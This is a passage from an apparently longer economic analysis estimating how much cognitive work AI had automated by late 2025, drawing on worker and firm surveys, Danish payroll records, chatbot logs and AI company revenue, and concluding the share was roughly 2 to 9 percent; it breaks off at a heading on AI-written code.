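One survey found that about 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at the end of 2025, but that it saved the workforce only about 2 percent of its hours. Most workers who used AI did so for a small part of the week, and it shortened that part by roughly a quarter.

Surveys like this one are evidence of what AI had actually automated, not of what it could readily do. Their results include several kinds of figures that are easy to confuse.

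### Five figures for one office

Suppose an insurance office employs 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. Thirty-five of them use AI for 5 hours a week, and each would need 2 more hours to do the same work without it. AI also sorts the incoming mail with nobody's help, which used to take someone 10 hours a week. Researchers could describe AI's role in this office in five ways:

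- **Firms that use AI:** 100 percent, since the only firm in the example uses it.
- **Workers who use AI:** 35 percent.
- **Hours in which people use AI:** 175 of 4,000, or 4.4 percent.
- **Hours saved:** 70 of 4,000, or 1.75 percent (35 percent of workers times 5 percent of their hours).
- **Tasks handed over entirely:** 10 of 4,000 hours, or 0.25 percent.

None of these measures is quite the share of work that AI has automated. The figure for hours saved is too low, because it subtracts the time people spend giving instructions and checking the results. If a letter used to take an hour and now takes 20 minutes of prompting and correcting, the clerk saves 40 minutes, though AI may have done all of the drafting.

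Without AI, the work that people now do with its help would take 245 hours (175 + 70). AI must have taken over at least the 70 hours saved and at most all 245. Adding the 10 hours for the mail gives a range of 80 to 255 hours, or 2.0 to 6.4 percent of the office's work. The same reasoning works for a whole country.

### What American workers report

The most detailed figures on AI use at work come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It began in 2020 and added questions about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, in August 2024. About 5,000 people answer each quarter. The economists who run it copy many of their questions from the US government's main household survey of employment, so they can check their results against a much larger sample.

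*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the share of all working hours that AI saves. It is calculated from the answers of people who used AI for work in the past week. They estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, choosing from ranges that run from less than one hour to more than four. Everyone who doesn't use AI is counted as saving zero hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming's companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, gives the share of workers who use AI for their job at all.

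| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI for their job | 31.0% | 40.7% | 45.2% |
| Hours in which people use AI | about 4% | about 6% | 6.3% |
| Hours saved | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The spring 2026 figure for hours of use comes from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which gives a starting point of 4.1 percent. The late 2025 figure is an interpolation that draws partly on a report from the certification company AI CERTs that the share was 5.7 percent in August 2025.

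An hour of AI use saves about 20 minutes, since 2.2 is roughly a third of 6.3. That rate has hardly changed. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reported the survey economists' earlier calculation that workers were 33 percent more productive in each hour they used AI.

The saving per user has hardly changed either. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that in November 2024, people who used AI that week saved 5.4 percent of their hours. In spring 2026, 39.2 percent of workers used it in a given week and the workforce as a whole saved 2.2 percent of its hours, or about 5.5 percent per user. Almost all of the growth in hours saved therefore came from more people using AI. This is surprising, given how much better the models became in 2025. Perhaps long-standing users did save more, but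 newcomers who rarely used AI pulled the average down.

AI saves more time in office jobs, but not dramatically more. In business and financial occupations, where nearly all the work is cognitive, time savings rose from 1.5 percent of hours in early 2025 to 3.3 percent at the end of the year, according to Bick and colleagues' breakdown by occupation.

Other surveys of users give savings of a similar size. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), based on a household survey, found that about a third of workers who used AI said it cut one or two hours from their tasks, which is 2.5 to 5 percent of a 40-hour week. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds* reports a much higher estimate from OpenAI of 40 to 60 minutes per employee per day, or 8 to 12.5 percent of an eight-hour day. But OpenAI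 sells the product and surveyed workers at nearly 100 enterprises that use AI, so its figure may be fair for firms committed to AI but does not represent the whole workforce.

### AI use, task by task

Since August 2025 the survey has also asked which tasks people use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pools four rounds with nearly 14,000 workers, from August 2025 to May 2026, a period centred on the cutoff. Each worker gave an occupation and saw the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for it. Workers ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly used AI for.

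Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In about four-fifths of occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it exceeded half in only 2.8 percent of tasks. That share was highest, at 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and it was zero for driving trucks and for collecting biological specimens from patients.

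If each ten-point band in the published distribution is counted at its midpoint, people used AI for an average of roughly 20 percent of their tasks. This figure includes any task where AI regularly helps with even a part, so it doesn't show that AI had reached Davidson's threshold. If tasks take roughly equal time, the 2 percent of hours saved means that AI shortened those tasks by only about a tenth.

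This suggests that wider use alone would not have brought the share of work actually automated to 20 percent. If every worker had used AI for every task and saved a tenth of the time on each, the total saving would have been only 10 percent of hours. AI would also have had to do more of each task. A firm that rebuilt its work around AI might well achieve that, but most people in the survey were probably adding a chatbot to their existing routine.

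Across tasks, the 2023 exposure scores by Eloundou and co-authors explain 7 percent of the variation in actual AI use when they count only what a language model can do alone, 34 percent when they give half credit to tasks that need extra software, and 44 percent when they give those tasks full credit. This modestly supports full credit, though the comparison concerns which tasks people use AI for most, not how much work AI can do. Across occupations, the exposure measures that Bick and colleagues highlight explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation.

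The exposure scores overestimate AI use most clearly in clerical jobs. They predicted that 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 7.6 percent did. For bank tellers, the predicted rate was 52 percent and the actual rate was 18 percent. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, which is similar to the invoice work described earlier, the predicted rate was 28 percent and the actual rate was 8 percent. Bick and colleagues think that confidentiality, compliance rules and fixed workflows may be part of the reason.

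Other predictions were too low. Construction equipment operators had a predicted rate of 20 percent but reported 61 percent. A few of the more surprising results may be noise, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included.

The task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. If some people regularly use AI for a task and others who do the same task never use it, their non-use is weak evidence that AI can't do the task.

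### One worker in five is not a fifth of the work

In July 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common tasks in knowledge work, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reported that for 20 percent of these workers, AI did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

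The survey doesn't directly measure the share of work automated, because it counts a worker who has handed over one task of ten the same as one who has handed over all ten. If 20 of 100 workers each hand over one of their ten tasks, AI has taken over 20 of 1,000 combinations of worker and task, or 2 percent. The survey still comes closer to measuring automation than most surveys do, since it asks about work that people had been doing.

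The published figures also give an upper limit. Analysing data was the most common task to hand over, at 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents (5.7 percent) and maintaining records (5.3 percent). The other seven tasks can't exceed 5.3 percent each, so the average over all ten is at most 5.5 percent. The share of combinations handed over is therefore between 2 and 5.5 percent. Leaving out tasks that a respondent doesn't do would raise this share. But the survey took place more than six months after the cutoff and covered only knowledge work.

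AI more often did part of a task than most or all of it. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 57 percent used AI for that task, but only 10 percent said it did most or all of the work. For every other task, that share was below 7 percent. People saved time on 37 percent of the tasks in which AI did part of the work and on 53 percent of those in which it did most or all. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before.

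Figures close to 20 percent turn up in this research again and again, and someone looking for confirmation of Davidson's threshold could pick from several:

- Roughly one in five US workers used AI on the job, by a Pew Research Center estimate from October 2025 that Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* cites.
- In an earlier poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, 20 percent of full-time workers said AI had taken over tasks they used to do themselves, as Futurism's *Task Masters* reported.
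- Between 17 and 20 percent of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

All of these figures count people or firms. Pew's is half the Real-Time Population Survey's, so surveys can differ widely even on who uses AI.

### What firms and executives report

The Census Bureau's figures on firms come from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a large survey conducted every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a special set of AI questions and found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms used AI more.

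The Census Bureau changed its question about AI in November 2025, so these figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Before then it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and afterwards about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for payroll might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Use was already growing quickly before the change. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

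In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, much higher than the 18 percent above. Much of the gap probably comes from which firms took part and how the researchers worded the question. The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm counts even if it uses AI for only one thing.

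The executives' other answers are more useful. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. These forecasts suggest they did not think AI had taken over a fifth of their office work, although executives may not know what their staff use AI for, or what it could do if their firms reorganised.

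### Payroll records in Denmark

If AI saves time, working hours or pay might change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had unusually good data for checking this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Statistics Denmark let them survey workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers, and link the answers to monthly government records of each person's hours and earnings. The 2024 survey round drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces.

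Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2024 they found no detectable difference in earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used AI every day and for workplaces that encouraged it. In an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), they estimated the average time saving at 3 percent.

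AI could have automated some work without reducing recorded hours, because some 85 percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. The lack of an effect on earnings is slightly stronger evidence that AI had automated little, because people who got noticeably more done might eventually have earned more, but employers don't always share such gains. The records also stop a year before the cutoff.

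The Danish study adds evidence that AI creates work as well as removing it. In workplaces with no AI policy, training or tools, about 8 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and the share was roughly double where employers actively supported their use. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of the new work fell on people who had never used a chatbot, including 10 percent of teachers in that group, who reported extra work mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. Surveys that measure only the time users save miss this added work.

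### What chat logs add

AI companies have another source of evidence in the logs of what people type into their chatbots. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into O\*NET tasks. OpenAI has also analysed ChatGPT conversations, and Microsoft's *Working with AI* analyses Copilot conversations. The logs don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover far more conversations than a survey could.

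Economists have used the logs to improve on exposure scores. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) draws on the tasks people actually use Claude for. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) used the Economic Index to study which steps of a job AI does. They found that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it, probably because a person then has to check only the last step in the series.

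But a log contains no record of the work that people do without AI, so it can show how AI use divides among tasks and not what share of all work AI does. Even the division among tasks is hard to interpret, as Bick and colleagues show with a simple identity:

chats about a task = amount of that work in the economy × share of it in which people use AI × chats needed each time

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers, 600 write routine emails, and 60 of those use AI for the task, with one chat each. Another 30 workers fix faulty software, and 18 of those use AI, with ten chats each. A log of these chats would contain 180 about software and 60 about emails, even though more than three times as many people use AI for emails.

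Deciding which task a chat belongs to is also difficult in practice. If an economics professor asks for help with some data, the work belongs under O\*NET's task "Research topics in area of expertise". Software that has only the text is more likely to choose a general task such as analysing data, which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of occupational exposure built from chat shares, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are likely to be inaccurate.

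The share of AI use for each type of task also differs between logs. The table shows the correlations between the sources' shares across 332 types of task, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI | | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic | | | 0.08 |

These figures make the logs look worse than they are. A single type of task accounts for between 50 and 64 percent of each company's disagreement with the survey, measured by squared differences. Comparing only how tasks rank by AI use raises the correlations to between 0.62 and 0.69 among the three logs, and to between 0.35 and 0.57 between the logs and the survey. Some disagreement is also natural, because programmers may prefer one chatbot and people writing letters another. The survey is an imperfect standard too, since it covers only ten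 tasks per occupation.

The logs are therefore reasonable evidence of which kinds of work AI does most, but they don't help much in estimating how much work it does in total. An occupation's score on a measure like observed exposure is not the share of its work that AI has automated.

### What the surveys get wrong

The estimate of 2 percent of hours saved could be too high or too low, for reasons that partly cancel out.

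People may overestimate how much time AI saves them. They have to imagine doing the week's work without it, which few have done. The lowest answer to the question is less than one additional hour, so they also can't report that AI slowed them down. Yet in Epoch AI's survey, about one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before. In a summary of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard warn that surveys alone may overstate AI's reach.

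The highest answer, four hours or more, could hide some very large savings. About a fifth of users chose it in November 2024, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). If these users really saved eight hours and the calculation credits them with four, the missing time averages 0.8 hours per user, or 2 percent of a 40-hour week. With a little under 40 percent of workers using AI each week, including that time would add about 0.8 percentage points to the estimate of 2 percent, a meaningful increase that doesn't change its general size.

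Some use of AI goes unnoticed. A worker who accepts a sentence suggested by an email program may not think of it as generative AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their usage figures as a lower bound. The steps inside a longer job are also easy to miss. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a data scientist asks AI for a report, and AI also fetches the data and runs the analysis, but nobody checks those steps separately. The data scientist might mention only the report when asked about AI use.

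The surveys also miss work that AI does without any employee using it. If a chatbot answers questions that a call centre used to handle, no employee has used AI or saved any time. The person who would have had the job may be working elsewhere, or may be unemployed and so not asked. The executives' answers suggest that this was still rare. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment. Assuming firms of equal size, if AI had let every firm in the remaining tenth manage with 5 percent fewer people, that would be 0.5 percent of jobs.

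Finally, some AI use doesn't replace human work. The Decoder reported that 75 percent of users in OpenAI's study said they could now do things they couldn't do before, such as programming or building technical tools. If a marketing assistant uses AI to write a small program that the firm would never have paid a programmer to write, the AI has been useful but hasn't automated work anyone was being paid to do.

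### A range for the end of 2025

In the United States at the end of 2025, people used AI in about 6 percent of working hours and saved another 2 percent. By the same limits as in the insurance office, AI had taken over at least 2 percent of the work, if the reports are accurate, and at most about 8 percent.

Converting this to Davidson's measure takes two more steps. The first is to adjust for pay. AI users are concentrated in management and professional jobs, so the work AI takes over probably pays better than average, perhaps by 20 percent. The second is to divide the result by cognitive work's share of all work, again taken as 65 to 80 percent. The table gives low, middle and high estimates.

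| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI took over from the people who use it | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Work AI took over that no worker reports | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Total, as a share of all hours | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Pay for that work, relative to the average | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cognitive work, as a share of all work | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of cognitive work automated in fact | 2% | 6% | 9% |

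The low estimate assumes that people overstate their time savings by a third. The middle estimate adds a little to the hours saved to account for work that AI did but people then had to check. The high estimate assumes that AI did half of all the work it helped with, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that AI seldom did most of a task.

Reaching 20 percent requires less plausible assumptions. If AI had done all the work it helped with, plus the unreported 1 percent, the middle column's adjustments would put its share of cognitive work at about 17 percent. That share would exceed 20 percent only if cognitive work also made up less than 54 percent of all work.

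AI had therefore probably automated between 2 and 9 percent of cognitive work in the United States by the end of 2025. The lower half of that range is more likely, because a share near 9 percent should have had a clearer effect on output than economists have found. The worldwide share was probably lower.

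## What AI revenue says about the share automated

AI companies' accounts can be used to check the surveys, which rely on workers' memories. If firms pay for AI to do work that people used to do, some company records the payment as revenue.

In 2023, estimates of the size of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Davidson took this as a sign at the time that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, since automating 1 percent would add about $500 billion a year to world output. He didn't know how reliable the estimates were, and they must have covered much more than chatbots, because Anthropic earned only $41 million that year.

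Although the 1 percent figure was rough, Davidson used it in his forecasts. He drew new parameter values whenever a simulation implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of research and development. This cut the median effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

### What AI companies earned in 2025

OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. The journalist Ed Zitron published these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), using audited accounts that the *Financial Times* verified. The 2025 revenue beat OpenAI's target, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

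Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion, up from $386 million. That figure became public in October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public. The table takes the filing's quarterly figures from *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) and the later ones from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Three of the quarterly figures come from subtracting the known quarters from totals for longer periods.

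| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | The same pace for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | $3 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $6 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

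The last column is a simple version of what companies call a run rate, which Fortune (2026) describes as full-year revenue projected from a shorter period. Run rates cause a lot of confusion when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, although its revenue for 2025 was only about half that. The run rate is more relevant to a cutoff of 31 December because it measures how fast customers were buying AI at the end of the year, while annual revenue measures how much they bought over the whole year.

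OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $17.7 billion in 2025. Google, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies also sell AI, but their AI sales are harder to estimate, partly because Google and Microsoft build AI into larger products such as search and office software. If these other companies together earned as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the total was about $35 billion.

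OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's research summary *Economic impact of AI*. If the rest had brought in revenue at the same rate, total AI revenue would have been roughly $60 billion to $90 billion. That is probably too high, since a lot of AI computing goes to tasks like choosing adverts and recommending videos.

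### Counting each dollar once

Much larger figures for "AI revenue" usually include sales of chips and cloud computing. Suppose an insurer pays OpenAI $100 to process claims. OpenAI pays $60 of that to Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft spends $30 of the $60 on chips. Sales by OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker add up to $190, but the insurer bought only $100 worth of AI.

Chip and cloud sales also include money that did not come from users of AI. Zitron reports that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue, so investors must have paid part of them. Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, and none of this investment is payment for work that AI has done.

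Some double counting can remain even among companies that sell AI. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers that Reuters did not name, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). That is about $1.1 billion. If these customers build Claude into their own software, their sales include some of the same money. OpenAI received $303 million from Microsoft, which sells products based on OpenAI's models, and $867 million from SoftBank, one of its main investors.

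Companies also record sales through cloud platforms differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic could record either $100 (gross) or $80 (net). According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic is understood to record some of these sales gross, while OpenAI records some of its own net. The gross amount is better for measuring automation because it is what the customer paid. None of these adjustments is likely to change the total by more than a few billion dollars.

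### From revenue to work replaced

The simplest test is to divide AI revenue by the world's total pay of about $50 trillion, which gives 0.07 percent for revenue of $35 billion. If all the revenue comes from work that people would otherwise have been paid to do, this is a floor on the share automated, since firms would rarely pay more for AI than for the people it replaces.

The true share should be higher, because AI usually charges much less than a person. If a bookkeeper charges $100 to sort a box of receipts and AI does it for $5, AI's revenue is $5 but it has replaced $100 of work. To correct for this, divide by the price ratio, which is AI's price as a share of what people would have cost:

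share automated in fact = AI revenue ÷ (price ratio × world pay)

If AI revenue was $50 billion and AI cost one-twentieth of the wage for the same work, it would have replaced $1 trillion of work, or 2 percent of the total. For the same revenue to pay for 20 percent of the work, AI would have to cost half a percent of the wage.

The table repeats the calculation with the three revenue figures for 2025.

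| AI's price as a share of the wage | Revenue of $17.7 billion | Revenue of $35 billion | Revenue of $90 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 7% | 18% |
| Price at which the share reaches 20% | 0.18% of the wage | 0.35% of the wage | 0.9% of the wage |

The results are shares of pay for all work. If cognitive work earns 65 percent of that pay, dividing the results by 0.65 converts them to shares of pay for cognitive work, so 1.4 percent becomes 2.2 percent.

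Davidson's 2023 estimate didn't adjust for the price of AI relative to human labor, though he noted in a footnote that AI's effect on output could be greater than its market size. With that adjustment, his conclusion that AI had replaced less than 1 percent of work holds only if AI cost at least a fifth of the wage for the same work, assuming a market of $100 billion, or at least a fiftieth, assuming a market of $10 billion.

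### How cheap AI is compared with people

The answer now depends almost entirely on the ratio of AI's price to the price of human labor, and tests of AI's work suggest that this ratio is very low. In GDPval, running GPT-5 cost less than 0.3 percent as much as paying an expert. For the legal invoices in *Better Bill GPT*, the ratio was about 1 percent. If firms had replaced people at GDPval's prices throughout the economy, $35 billion would have paid for about a quarter of the world's work. Revenue alone therefore can't rule out 20 percent automation.

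But customers pay far more than 0.35 percent of the wage for each hour of work that AI saves them. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo 2026) reports one clue from the filing, that users of Claude's business version who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Suppose an office worker earns $30 an hour, or about $4,800 a month. If AI's price were 0.35 percent of the wage, a $75 monthly bill would mean that AI had done about $21,000 worth of work, more than four times what the worker earns. Even a $20 bill would mean that AI had done more than the worker's whole job.

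The time savings in the surveys imply a much higher ratio. People who used AI in a given week saved about 5.5 percent of their hours, which would be worth $264 a month to this worker's employer. A monthly AI bill of $75 is 28 percent of that, and a bill of $20 is 8 percent.

A similar calculation works for the United States as a whole. American workers earn about $10 trillion a year, going by the figures in the *Iceberg Index*, so the 2 percent of hours that AI saved in late 2025 was worth about $200 billion. If American firms and workers paid $10 billion for AI at work, the price ratio was 5 percent, and if they paid $20 billion, it was 10 percent. This suggests that one-twentieth is a reasonable price ratio, and perhaps a low one, but it isn't independent evidence of how much AI had automated, because it starts from the survey's estimate of hours saved.

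The ratio is much higher in practice than in the tests, partly because a subscription costs the same however little someone uses it. People also repeat requests, throw away answers, and use AI for things nobody would have been paid to do. A price per completed task excludes these costs.

Some firms probably get close to the test prices. 第一财经's *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026), an article by a Chinese financial news outlet, describes an entrepreneur in San Jose who had a team of 20 people two years earlier. He now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code, and credits AI with part of the difference. If 18 people earned $100,000 each and AI replaced half their work, it would save $900,000 a year. An AI bill of $9,000 would be 1 percent of that. But for AI to have automated 20 percent of the world's work on 2025's revenue, it would have had to be even cheaper on average across all its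 paying customers.

### Who keeps the savings

A low price ratio means that most of the value of AI's work goes to people and companies other than the model's maker. In an example from 第一财经, a firm keeps $20 of its cost savings as profit, while its cloud provider and the company that built its AI agent get $5 each. Some of the rest goes to the firm's customers through lower prices, and the model's maker gets only part of what is left.

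The article responded to a $30 trillion figure that people used for Anthropic's potential market before the company went public. Anthropic had not explained the figure. 第一财经 interprets it as the value of all the work in which AI might take part, which would be about three-fifths of all pay worldwide. Treating it as a revenue forecast would mean assuming that AI companies can charge as much as the people they replace while competing with one another.

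OpenAI and Anthropic both made losses in 2025, but the formula needs the price that customers actually paid, whether or not it covered the seller's costs. Investors also don't seem to have paid for much of the work that OpenAI's models did. The direct cost of providing its services was $7.5 billion, well below its revenue, and more than half of the $34 billion it spent that year went on research and development.

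### Why automation can grow faster than revenue

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to "The plunging price of thought" (September 2026), a report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They measured performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast.

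Revenue can therefore stay flat while AI does far more work. Suppose a firm pays $13,000 to have AI read 100,000 invoices. A year later the same work costs $1,000, so if the firm has 1.3 million invoices to read, it still spends $13,000. The same price fall across the whole economy would lower a ratio of 1/20 to 1/260. Revenue of $35 billion would then pay for 18 percent of the world's work, up from 1.4 percent at the earlier price.

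Customers haven't spent their savings this way. Few firms have thirteen times as many invoices to read, and many would rather pay for a better model that can do harder work. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is 3 or 4 percent of what the quarter's revenue would otherwise have been, compared with Epoch AI's 47 percent for a fixed level of performance.

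AI also gets cheaper in ways that the $600 million doesn't include. A new model may finish a task with less computation, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Claude Opus 5. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion that quarter. Its customers were using much more AI, and falling prices kept only a small part of that growth from showing up in revenue.

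Because of the price trend, a dollar of AI revenue in 2025 may represent more work than a dollar in 2023, so Davidson's test becomes less reliable over time unless somebody updates the price ratio. Evidence from 2026, such as the $75 bill, may also make AI look cheaper than it was in 2025. If so, 2025's revenue paid for less work than that evidence suggests, which makes 20 percent even harder to reach.

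### Revenue that replaces no paid work

Some of AI companies' revenue doesn't come from automation in Davidson's sense. A person who pays for ChatGPT to plan meals or practise Spanish adds to OpenAI's revenue, but usually nobody loses paid work as a result.

Firms also pay for experiments. A bank that buys 5,000 subscriptions to find out whether AI is useful counts as a large customer from the first month, even if most of its staff never log in. Other firms use paid AI for work they would never have paid a person to do, such as summarising every meeting.

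Because of these uses, even 0.07 percent isn't a strict floor. If half of the $35 billion came from consumers, experiments and new work, the estimate at a price ratio of one-twentieth would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 percent. But also subtracting spending on wasted subscriptions and unhelpful answers would count it twice when using the office worker's ratios of 8 and 28 percent, which already include it because they divide the whole bill by the time saved.

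### Work that brings in no revenue

Revenue also leaves out a lot of the work done with AI. Someone who drafts a client letter with a free chatbot may save an hour, but no AI company gets paid. A firm that runs an open model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers pays for chips and electricity but not for the model. Companies that develop AI also use it themselves, and a Google programmer who writes code with Google's model doesn't generate a sale. When a software company adds AI to a product without raising the price, its accounts may show no AI revenue.

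This missing work could easily be larger than the work customers pay for. But if paid AI did 1.4 percent of the world's work, unpaid AI would have to do another 18.6 percent, about 13 times as much, to bring the total to 20 percent.

Epoch AI's estimate of computing power makes that hard to believe for open models and internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at least a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so everyone else had at most four times as much. Even if everyone else's had all been replacing paid work as efficiently as theirs, the total work replaced would be about five times what these three companies' AI replaced. That is the $90 billion column in the table, or 3.6 percent of all work at a price ratio of one-twentieth. This isn't a strict limit, because small open models can do some tasks with much less computation.

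Free chatbots are a bigger gap in the revenue figures, because the AI companies run them on their own chips. Surveys of working time cover free use and open models, since they ask people about any use of AI, paid or not. They still find only small time savings.

### Which shares fit the revenue

AI use grew fast during 2025, so the share automated at the end of December was higher than the full-year totals imply. Anthropic's run rate was then about twice its revenue for the year. OpenAI was growing more slowly, but if the whole industry's run rate was also twice its revenue for the year, that run rate was $70 billion. At a price ratio of one-twentieth, AI would then have replaced 2.8 percent of the world's work, or a little over 4 percent of cognitive work.

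If AI had automated 20 percent of all work with $70 billion in revenue, it would have charged an average of 0.7 percent of the wages for that work. Counting only cognitive work, which accounts for 65 percent of pay, the figure rises to about 1.1 percent. AI reached such prices on individual tasks in tests, but ordinary users' bills and time savings suggest an average several times higher. AI is therefore very unlikely to have automated 20 percent of cognitive work by the end of 2025. Even 10 percent would require an average price of about 2 percent of wages, or a great deal of unpaid use. Anything from 1 to 5 percent fits the revenue without strained assumptions, which makes the lower half of the range from the surveys more likely.

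Revenue is much weaker evidence against 20 percent if the question is what AI could readily do, because it measures only what customers have already bought. A model released in December 2025 could have been capable of doing a tenth of the world's office work and still have earned almost nothing by the end of the year.

Anthropic's sales in early 2026 show how quickly purchases can catch up with what models can already do. The company's revenue from January to March was $4.7 billion, more than in all of 2025. Some of this came from new models, but some probably came from customers finding new uses for models that existed at the cutoff, or from new products built around those models. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic introduced in January 2026, spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage, according to the company's filing.

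Revenue from 2026 is harder to interpret because most customers had probably moved by then to models that didn't exist in 2025, and the accounts don't show how much of the work the older models could have done. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. At the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, and if AI's price is one-twentieth that of the human labor it replaces, Anthropic's AI alone would be replacing 2.7 percent of the world's work.

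## Whether coding had passed 20 percent first

AI wrote about half of Google's new code in autumn 2025. Programmers were among the heaviest users of AI, so software is the field where it was most likely to have already taken over a fifth of the work. But the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of a programmer's job it does, and programmers earn only a small part of the world's pay.

### What "AI-written code" counts

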